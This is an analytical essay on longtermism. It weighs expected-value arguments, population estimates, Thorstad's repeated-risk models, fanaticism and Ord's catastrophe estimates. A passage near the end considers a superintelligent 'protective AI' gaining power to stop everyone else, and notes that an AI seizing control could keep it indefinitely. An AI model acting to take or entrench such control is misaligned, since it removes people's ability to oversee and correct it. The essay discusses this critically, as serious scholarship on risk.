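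Philosophers have also proposed handling moral disagreement by weighting each theory by its probability of being true. Cremer and Kemp point out that total utilitarianism still tends to determine the decision under this approach when large future populations are counted. Suppose we give total utilitarianism a 1% chance of being right, and 100 trillion lives are at stake under that theory. Weighted by that probability, this counts as a trillion lives, which easily outweighs the eight billion people alive today, even if we are 99% sure of a theory that counts only them.

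### What surveys of the public find

Most longtermists think the worst part of human extinction is the step from nearly wiping out humanity to wiping it out completely, because only then is the whole future lost. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether other people agree that extinction is "uniquely bad" in this way, compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. Its three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students, totalled 2,507 people.

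Participants thought human extinction should be prevented, but only 23% judged it uniquely bad. When the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, the share rose to 50%. When they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today, it reached 77%. Participants were also more likely to call extinction uniquely bad when the species was a nonhuman animal.

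Critics can cite these results to say that fewer than a quarter of people start with the longtermist judgement, while longtermists can reply that people reach it once they think about the future. But the 77% had to assume that the future will be very good, which is itself disputed, so their answers show what follows from that premise, not whether people believe it. On total utilitarianism, Caviola and other psychologists found in 2022 that people tended to think it good to create happy people, though Cremer and Kemp note that this depended on the context.

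People who think extinction would be very bad don't necessarily think it is urgent. Someone may consider it the worst thing that could happen and still rank housing above it because she thinks extinction is very unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) treats badness, likelihood and importance as separate subjects.

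### A case that counts only the living

Longtermists may not need the public to share their moral views. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They think the usual longtermist argument proves too much, because it supports policies that would get any government voted out. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and build underground colonies whose residents never come out.

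Some longtermists deny that they are committed to such policies. A person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a state may demand of its citizens. Similarly, most people who value foreigners' lives equally don't think a state may take everything its citizens own to help foreigners. This is a reasonable defence of longtermism, but a finance ministry can't use it to work out how much to spend, the way it can use cost-benefit analysis.

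The method prices small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them. If 10,000 people each pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they pay $7 million to save one life on average. American agencies already use such figures for road safety and pollution. Shulman and Thornley take $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and apply it to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people.

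| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Risk of such a catastrophe in the next 100 years | 17% |
| Risk in the next ten years, if it is the same every decade | about 1.85% |
| Cost of their programme for ten years | under $400 billion |
| Assumed reduction in the ten-year risk | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
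| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value for Americans already alive | $517 billion |

The programme includes better protective equipment and prototype vaccines against pandemics, a network to look for new pathogens in waste water, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. The benefits exceed the costs even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley consider their assumptions cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction and less pessimistic values for a life and for discounting, the programme would return more than $20 for every dollar.

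So the argument avoids the contested moral premises but still depends on disputed factual estimates. The 17% combines three of Ord's estimates for the century: 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative. Without AI, the risk falls to about 8% for the century and about 0.8% for the decade. To achieve the same reduction, the programme would then have to remove about an eighth of the risk instead of about an eighteenth. The nuclear estimate also depends on the war killing five billion people, most of them through famine after a nuclear winter. Shulman thinks such a famine is less likely than some of the researchers he and Thornley cite do, though both still expect deaths in the billions.

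The assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption vividly but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious values, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the conclusion would survive a modest error but fail if the true effect were half what they assume.

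One part of their case is much more solid. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad in a century, or a risk of roughly 1% a year. Reducing that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the cost of the programme's pandemic measures. This argument depends on the measures working well enough, but not on an estimate of the probability of an unprecedented event.

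### Which policies need the contested morality

The case for preparing for pandemics or reducing the risk of nuclear war doesn't depend on the contested moral premises. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the harm to living people, therefore favours reducing the risk of nuclear war more strongly than longtermism does. The case for public spending on AI safety doesn't depend on those premises either, if the estimates of the risk are anywhere near right.

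The case for refuges does depend on some concern for the future. These large shelters could let a small group survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, but they would save hardly any of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods" and propose funding them with what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, as governments already do for wilderness that few voters will visit. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion. Voters would need only a mild concern for future people, which many may have, and would not have to accept that the future outweighs the present.

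Shulman and Thornley add that a government following their approach would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that the best measures are cheap enough to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that each further measure has less danger left to remove. In their example, two measures would each halve the danger from engineered pathogens. If the danger starts at 1%, the first measure removes half a percentage point and the second removes only a quarter. The reasoning is plausible, but the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly the returns fall.

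Private giving is harder to justify without the contested moral premises. A 0.1-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people saves five million lives on average. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, which is good value for a government that values a life at $7 million. But an antimalarial bednet programme saves a life for about $4,000. Even with Shulman and Thornley's preferred reduction of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 per life, four times as much as bednets. Some measures in the $400 billion programme must be better value than the average, and a donor might find one that saves people alive today for less than bednets do. Otherwise, to justify moving money from malaria to existential risk, a donor has to count the people who would live later or find another reason why extinction is worse than the deaths it would involve.

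Treating a permanent technological plateau as a catastrophe also requires the contested moral premises, as does accepting many deaths now in return for a tiny improvement in humanity's chance of settling the galaxy. Cremer and Kemp are most afraid of the second conclusion. Justifying those deaths would require defending the moral premises and also showing that the future is likely to be as large as longtermists hope and that what we do now can secure it.

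## The vast future and whether safety now secures it

Longtermists estimate how many people could live in the future by multiplying assumptions about how many can live at once, how long humanity will last and how far it will spread. Their figures run from about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) lives to 10⁵⁸. Even the smallest is more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today, so a tiny chance of saving that many lives looks valuable. But humanity has to survive for a very long time to have so many descendants, and preventing a catastrophe this century doesn't prevent later ones.

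### Where the large numbers come from

Bostrom's 2013 article begins with a case he considers conservative. It assumes that one billion people, about an eighth of today's population, live on Earth at any time, each for 100 years. This continues for the billion years or so before the planet becomes less habitable, which is about 5,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. These assumptions give a total of 10¹⁶ lives.

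His figure of 10⁵⁸ comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced on the discussion forum LessWrong as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. In this scenario, self-replicating probes travel at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light and reach as many stars as the expansion of the universe allows. Our descendants surround each star with solar collectors and use the energy to run extremely efficient computers. Over the lifetimes of the stars, these computers perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations. Simulating a human brain for 100 years takes about 10²⁷ operations, so the computers could simulate 10⁵⁸ lives of that length.

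The table sets these two figures beside some of those that Greaves and MacAskill take from a report by Toby Newberry.

| Scenario | Population and duration | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10 billion lives per century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, until it becomes less habitable | 1 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
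| Solar System, biological humans | 10¹⁹ lives per century for 10 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way, biological humans | 10²⁵ lives per century for 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10³⁴ lives per century for 10 trillion years | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable stars, simulated humans | Computers running for the lifetimes of the stars | 10⁵⁸ |

Bostrom calls 10⁵⁸ a minimum because computers could do more work once the universe has cooled. But the figure assumes a civilisation that can build all this, wants to fill the universe with simulated people and has no alien neighbours competing for the stars. It also assumes that the simulations are conscious, since otherwise there would be nobody whose life could go well. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that expanding alien civilisations might leave humanity a much smaller share, and another suggested dividing by 1,000 "or something",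 which would still leave 10⁵⁵. A third complained that such numbers give "a quantitative vibe to something we know very little about".

Bostrom uses the smaller figure, 10¹⁶ lives, to show how much a slight reduction in risk could be worth. One millionth of one percentage point is 0.000001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ gives 10⁸, so the reduction is worth as much as saving 100 million people. With 10⁵⁸ lives at stake, it would be worth 10⁵⁰ lives.

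### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill compare the most good that money can do in the near future with the good it can do in the far future, again using bednets as the near-term benchmark. They prove that if some other spending does many times more good in the far future than bednets do now, without net near-term harm, then any option close to the best must get most of its value from the far future. This is one half of strong longtermism, and the other half follows once they set aside options that do net near-term harm.

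In the 2021 version of their paper on strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill claim only that the available long-term benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones. They deny that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms. *Against longtermism*, a critic's post about an earlier draft, describes strong longtermism as a philosophy of simply ignoring the consequences of our actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years.

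Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. The largest scenarios dominate this average. Someone who gives biological humans a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way gets 10³² expected lives from that possibility alone. Greaves and MacAskill accept that readers may distrust an argument driven by such scenarios, so they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ lives and then with the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴.

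| Spending | Lives saved per $100 if the future holds 10²⁴ | If it holds 10¹⁸ | If it holds 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 ($71 million) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km across ($1.2 billion) | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger healthcare systems against pandemics ($250 billion) | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety ($1 billion) | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
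| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The argument still holds if the estimate is cut to 10¹⁸ future lives. At 10¹⁴, however, pandemic spending is slightly less cost-effective than bednets, and finding more asteroids is far less so. The original asteroid survey still beats bednets, but it can't be funded again, so AI safety is the only remaining candidate.

The AI figure assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill support the 0.1% with expert surveys, in which most estimates are higher. They write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for the effect of the spending. So a sceptic who rejects space settlement and digital minds can still reach their conclusion, but only by relying on the least tested number in the table.

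Longtermists can fall back on the argument that even if no current project does more good than bednets, a society could pay for research to find a better one, or put money in a fund for future opportunities. This makes it harder to show that nothing useful can be done, though someone still has to find a worthwhile project and future governments have to spend the money as intended.

Another objection is that the effects of our actions fade, so what we do today makes no predictable difference in a million years. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and agree that it is true of some decisions. They argue that it fails when the world could settle into one of several lasting conditions. Extinction is the obvious example, because humanity would almost certainly never evolve again. They say survival is also persistent, since humanity can expect to last a very long time.

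But extinction is permanent, whereas surviving one century doesn't guarantee surviving the next. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 50% chance that there will be no future people would only halve the expected number of future people. That is right if humanity faces the risk once, but if it faces a 50% risk every century, its chance of surviving ten centuries is about one in a thousand.

### What repeated risk does to the future

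In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad works out how repeated risk affects the value of preventing extinction. He starts with a model from Ord's book and accepts expected value and total utilitarianism for the sake of argument, so longtermists can't reject his result over a difference in moral outlook.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives it, which has a probability of 1 − r. It gets the value of the next century with a probability of (1 − r)², and so on. The value of the whole future is therefore

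V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20% per century, but 99v if the risk is 1%.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, we get v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the rest of the future, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

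fr × v/r = fv

The risk has dropped out of the answer. The table shows what happens when we remove a tenth of this century's risk.

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving this century, before and after | 80%, then 82% | 99%, then 99.1% |
| Value if we survive this century | 5v | 100v |
| Value of the future, before and after | 4v, then 4.1v | 99v, then 99.1v |
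| Gain | 0.1v | 0.1v |

When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut in risk is more likely to save us, but the future it saves will probably be shorter. These effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

Ten billion lives is a large gain, but it is only a millionth of 10¹⁶. A project that cut this century's risk by a trillionth of its original size would save an expected 0.01 lives, and Thorstad suggests that lifting a few people out of poverty might be better.

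Comparing cuts of the same proportion may be unfair, since going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. If we compare cuts of one percentage point instead, the cut is worth less on the pessimist's view. It is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and v when the risk is 1%, because the future it protects is 20 times as long at the lower risk. The headline of a news page from Thorstad's university, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), is slightly wrong about this. Thorstad argues that reducing the risk is worth more if the risk was low to begin with, not that optimists are better at reducing it.

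Longtermists can object that later centuries may be better or more populous than this one. At a risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, 4.5v if it grows with the square of that number, and about 60v if it grows with the cube. Growth raises the value of this reduction, but far more for optimists, who think the risk is low. With squared growth and a risk of 0.2% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000v.

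We might also reduce the risk in later centuries, perhaps by founding lasting institutions. But if the risk starts at 20% per century, even a 10% cut in every century is worth only five-ninths of v, while a 90% cut is worth 45v.

We can use the model to check the AI row in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. Their figures imply that $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. With ten billion lives per century and a constant total risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives, so the $100 saves an expected 0.05 lives, twice as many as bednets would. About a fifth of that benefit falls within this century, so the far-future part is only 1.6 times the bednet figure. A donor might reasonably choose AI safety on these numbers, but the ratio is far smaller than the enormous one behind strong longtermism.

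### The time of perils

Longtermists who think the present risk is high can recover that ratio if the risk will soon fall and stay low. This is the time-of-perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If we survive this century, we can expect a future worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises our chance of survival by two percentage points, so the gain is

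0.02 × 10,000v = 200v

This is 2,000 times the gain under constant risk, although the present danger and our effect on it are the same.

The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts two centuries instead of one, the gain falls to 160v. With ten centuries it is about 27v, and with 50 it is back to 0.1v, because humanity has only about a one-in-70,000 chance of surviving 50 centuries at a 20% risk per century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on protection, since a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she should try to enjoy the time she has.

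Safety also has to last. Suppose humanity normally keeps the risk at 0.01%, but in one century out of every thousand it becomes careless and the risk returns to 20%. The average risk is then about 0.03%, and the gain from our efforts this century falls from 200v to about 67v.

Bostrom's conservative scenario, which yields 10¹⁶ future lives, lasts ten million centuries. At a risk of 0.01% per century, humanity can expect to last only about 10,000 centuries. To have a good chance of lasting ten million, our descendants would have to keep the risk to about one in ten million per century.

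### Reasons to expect lasting safety

The reasoning that makes people pessimistic about this century also seems to count against the hypothesis. They think the risk is high because we have invented dangerous technologies, and our descendants will probably invent more powerful ones. So they need a reason to expect protection to catch up.

**Space settlement** would protect humanity well against natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets at about the same time. But Ord puts the natural risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole, so removing all of it would barely change the total. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. He also suspects that people who had deliberately released a pandemic could get it to other planets.

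He is right about the machine, which could attack by radio, but he may have judged the pandemic too quickly. The journey to Mars takes months, so a colony that could feed itself would have time to notice an outbreak on Earth and turn ships away, but no such colony exists. Settlements around other stars would be safer because of the distance, but they are probably millennia away, and at a risk of 20% per century we would have only about an 11% chance of surviving one millennium.

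**Growing wealth** might make people buy more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in an economic model in 2020, and Thorstad considers it one of the best. In the model, society divides its workers between producing things to consume (C) and producing safety (H). The risk at any time is

risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, β measures how strongly safety work lowers it, and δ sets the overall level. As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocates its workers in the best way therefore moves more of them into safety. If β isn't too small compared with ε, the risk eventually falls towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

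Thorstad replies that most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from technology, not consumption. Buying more furniture doesn't make an engineered virus more dangerous. Aschenbrenner's proofs don't automatically carry over if we replace consumption with technology, because technology also helps to produce safety. Some safety research is dangerous too. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, since people could also use them to send an asteroid towards the Earth.

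The assumption that societies allocate their workers in the best way is even more doubtful. A country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others. Longtermists complain that the world spends far too little on reducing existential risk. Richer countries tend to buy more protection from ordinary dangers, and I see no reason for this to stop, but the hypothesis requires existential risk to fall by a factor of about 2,000.

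**Greater wisdom** would lower the risk, according to Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad estimates how much unity could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's population that began to act for everyone would have 20 times as many people to protect, so it should care up to 20 times as much about preventing extinction. He thinks even this great improvement would be orders of magnitude too small. Neither Ord nor Sagan explains in detail how wisdom would lower the risk by enough.

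**Protective AI** could in principle do what the others can't. A superintelligent system with the goal of protecting humanity might detect and stop every dangerous experiment for as long as civilisation lasted. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote and sets it aside as too large for the paper. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends most on the premise that AI will become extremely powerful, which people who think existential risk is high usually accept.

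Greaves and MacAskill give a reason to think such a system would last. Software can copy itself indefinitely and doesn't age, so an AI that gained control could keep it as long as civilisation survived. They make this point while discussing a dictator who passes power to an AI that shares his goals, and that AI would last just as long. To end the time of perils well, people would have to build the system safely, give it enough power to stop everyone else, and choose goals that nobody would regret even a million years later. Nobody has yet shown in detail why that combination is likely.

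So none of these arguments shows that the hypothesis is probable, but a longtermist doesn't need it to be. If there is only a 1% chance that the risk falls as in the example above, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% for ever, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 2.1v, or 21 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay constant. To remove the far future from the calculation, a critic has to show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely, and Thorstad shows only that it is poorly supported.

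### Three alleged mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to longtermists' published calculations. *Ethics* published a version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024).

In his example, Bostrom allegedly confuses the risk in one century with the total risk over all of them. He values a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk at 10⁻⁸ of the 10¹⁶ lives, which is right only if the reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. But humanity can't have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting those ten million centuries unless the risk per century is below about two in a million, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now. The seemingly tiny reduction may therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century, and most of that cut would be up to people who haven't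 been born.

Thorstad concedes that Bostrom's claim isn't strictly false. The claim is also less misleading if the time-of-perils hypothesis is true. If risk will be practically zero after this century, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ raises humanity's chance of having its whole future by about 10⁻⁸.

The next alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the risk from everything that a project doesn't address. Preventing a pandemic does little for people in the year 10,000 if a war kills everyone first. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of reducing the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its original size. They assume that $250 billion would be enough and that, without extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. The table gives the cost per year of life saved, before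 and after Thorstad's corrections.

| Biological extinction risk per century | Original estimate | With a total risk of 20% per century | Also reducing only this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

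The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so after both corrections bednets are more cost-effective in every row. Some of the corrected costs would still be acceptable to a government that values a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate of the biological risk matters as much as anything Thorstad corrects. In the last column, the cost varies by a factor of more than 12,000 depending on the estimate, while his corrections raise the costs in the lower two rows by a factor of about 2,000.

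The last alleged mistake is to assume there will be as many people as there is room for. Thorstad points out that the longtermist figures are estimates of capacity, while demographers study how many children people have. Women worldwide have an average of about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and in 2022 the average was 1.8 in the United States and 1.1 in South Korea. A population eventually shrinks if the average stays below about two. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If there are 30 billion, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves 300 lives instead of 100 million.

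Some people expect groups that have many children to become a larger share of the population and reverse the decline in birth rates. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too. Others expect technology to make raising children easier, but he points out that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons to doubt a quick reversal, but a projection to the end of humanity extends a trend of a few generations over many centuries. Thorstad also accepts that digital minds could multiply much faster than humans if someone designed them to, so a longtermist who expects digital minds has little reason to worry about human birth rates.

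In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) accuses Thorstad of making mistakes himself. The post was originally called *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*. He begins from the possibility of a very large future population living excellent lives, and mentions an estimate of 10⁵² people. If there is a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² people and a 99% chance of one with 30 billion, the expected population is still about 10⁵⁰. Thorstad's figures can therefore be right in the most likely case and have almost no effect on the expected value.

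A commenter in a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* complained instead that Thorstad hadn't found any errors in moral mathematics. He had questioned assumptions about risk and population but left the calculation itself, a sum over everyone's well-being, untouched. This seems right about the title, but it also concedes something to the critics, since the published results depended heavily on assumptions that their authors had not discussed much.

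Thorstad also argues that if longtermists missed three factors that change the answer by orders of magnitude, they have probably missed others. That should make us less confident in any of these calculations, including his, because a missing factor could also raise the value of reducing risk.

### How fast humanity might spread

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney asks how low the risk would have to be for the longtermist choice to be better. As Thorstad presents it, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, which is comparable to what good global health programmes achieve. The other slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years.

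After that, humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star it reaches adds 5% of the value of life on Earth today. The expected value of the second option is

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the probability of survival, vₑ is the value of life on Earth and vₛ is the value added by each settled star. At speed s, humanity has reached n(st) stars after t years. The last factor, e^(−rt), is the probability that humanity survives that long if the annual risk of extinction is r. The integral adds this up over the whole future.

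On Tarsney's estimates, the longtermist option is better if the annual risk is below 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century. This threshold is much easier to meet than the 0.01% in the earlier example, because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Humanity would still have to cut its risk to less than a twelfth of Ord's one in six.

Thorstad thinks the assumed pace of settlement is too fast, because people who reach an empty planet have little reason to leave until it becomes crowded. He assumes that this takes 1,000 years and that the next star is five light-years away, which slows the expansion to 0.5% of the speed of light. The longtermist option is then better only if the risk is below about 0.145% per century. His figure of 1,000 years is also a guess, but a single assumption about settlers' motives can change the required level of safety almost tenfold.

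### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Suppose a stranger offers to save 10³⁰ people by magic if you give him $10, and you think there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. The expected value of paying him is ten billion lives, so anyone who simply maximises expected value should pay. Philosophers call this willingness to pursue tiny chances of enormous gains fanaticism, and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with maximising expected value.

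Critics suspect longtermists of the same mistake. In his 2013 article, Bostrom supposes that his estimate for simulated minds has only a 1% chance of being right. Even then, he writes, lowering existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ would do as much good as saving 10²⁰ lives. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument holds under changes to most of its assumptions about value, but they admit that it may depend on how it treats very small probabilities.

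A small chance of making a difference isn't always suspicious, because many small chances can add up to one that nobody would ignore. The chance that your seat belt will save your life on a particular trip is far below one in a million, but seat belts save many lives across millions of drivers. Similarly, $100 for AI safety may lower the risk by one in a trillion, but if Greaves and MacAskill are right, $1 billion lowers it by one in 100,000, and larger sums may do more.

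Their low estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives can come from a different kind of small number, a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will fill the Solar System. More donations don't change that chance unless they also help to settle space. The chance also isn't based on any observed frequency, so nobody can say why it should be one in a billion instead of one in a trillion.

One proposed solution is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. But any particular threshold is hard to justify, and people could ignore a large risk by dividing it into many small ones.

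Fanaticism is also arguably harder to reject than it looks. Suppose you can save ten people for certain. You would probably give that up for a 99% chance of saving 1,000. Then you might accept a slightly smaller chance of saving 100,000, and so on, with each swap reducing the remaining probability by 1% and multiplying the number of people by 100. After 2,000 swaps, you have about a two-in-a-billion chance of saving anyone. If the last gamble is absurd, at least one of the swaps must have been a mistake, but each looked sensible, so it is hard to say which one to refuse. The stranger's critics therefore need a better theory than "ignore small chances", though the argument doesn't prove that we should pay him.

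A longtermist can avoid most of this dispute by using the figure of 10¹⁴ lives and asking how likely the time-of-perils hypothesis has to be. Suppose AI safety spending achieves only a hundredth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume. Then $100 saves one life in expectation if the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and almost none if it stays at 20%. To prefer AI safety to bednets, a donor must think the hypothesis at least 2.5% likely. That threshold rises to 25% if the spending achieves only a thousandth of what they assume. Neither probability is tiny, but no one has evidence to establish which threshold applies or whether the hypothesis is likely enough to meet it.

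## Where the probabilities of catastrophe come from

Longtermist calculations need an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, and writers often borrow Ord's figure of one in six for the next hundred years. Ord reached that total in *The Precipice* by estimating each danger separately. Shulman and Thornley, for example, built their own figure of 17% from some of those separate estimates.

### Taking one in six apart

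| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1 billion | Frequencies |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million | Frequencies |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | Frequencies, plus judgement about survival |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | History, plus judgement |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Climate models, plus judgement |
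| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Climate models, plus judgement |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Judgement, informed by a survey |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | Judgement |

On these figures, the chance of at least one catastrophe on the list is about 18%, or roughly one in six. Almost all of that risk comes from the last four rows. Without them, the total would be about one in 300. One of those four rows covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, so there can't be direct evidence about them.

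Only the estimates of natural risk can be checked against humanity's long survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would be about one in 500 million. At one in 1,000 per century it would be 14%, and at one in 10,000 it would be 82%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against a high natural risk. The check isn't perfect, because only survivors can do the calculation. Cremer and Kemp add that these estimates assume people in the Palaeolithic were exactly as vulnerable as we are.

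For nuclear war and climate change, Ord had to judge for himself whether the survivors would rebuild, which climate models can't show.

Toby Ord explained his estimate of the risk from AI in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He gave about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about an 80% chance that, if they do, we would stay in charge of our future. That makes the risk 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

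Cremer and Kemp complain that this estimate relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which they think has questionable value for determining whether AI is an existential risk. The survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, does support the 50%. Its 352 respondents collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061, so Ord was more cautious than they were. But the survey doesn't support his 20% chance of losing control. Asked to suppose that such machines exist, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. With that figure, Ord's total for AI would have been 2.5%. The estimate therefore relies more on Ord's own judgement than Cremer and Kemp suggest, and he calls the case for AI risk the "most speculative" one for any major risk in his book.

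In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers not to treat any of these numbers as completely objective or precise, since "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". A forum post that quotes these caveats, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, adds that people may anchor on the numbers, meaning that they shift their own guesses towards a number they have heard.

If each of Ord's estimates is right only to the nearest factor of ten, the AI risk could be from about 3% to 32%. If all the estimates were off by that much in the same direction, the total could be as low as 6% or as high as about 50%. Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord's method justifies the scientific credibility that a lay reader will see in "one in six".

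### What Ord has changed since

In a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord went through four of the risks again but gave no new numbers. The old ones were rounded, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed much. He said that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

On climate, Ord pointed to two pieces of good news. Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of the four that scientists commonly use, well below the one behind many of the most dire predictions. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of more warming than that. The newer range is 2.5°C to 4°C, with a 95% chance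 that warming is below 5°C. Much of the existential risk came from the extreme cases, so the risk fell.

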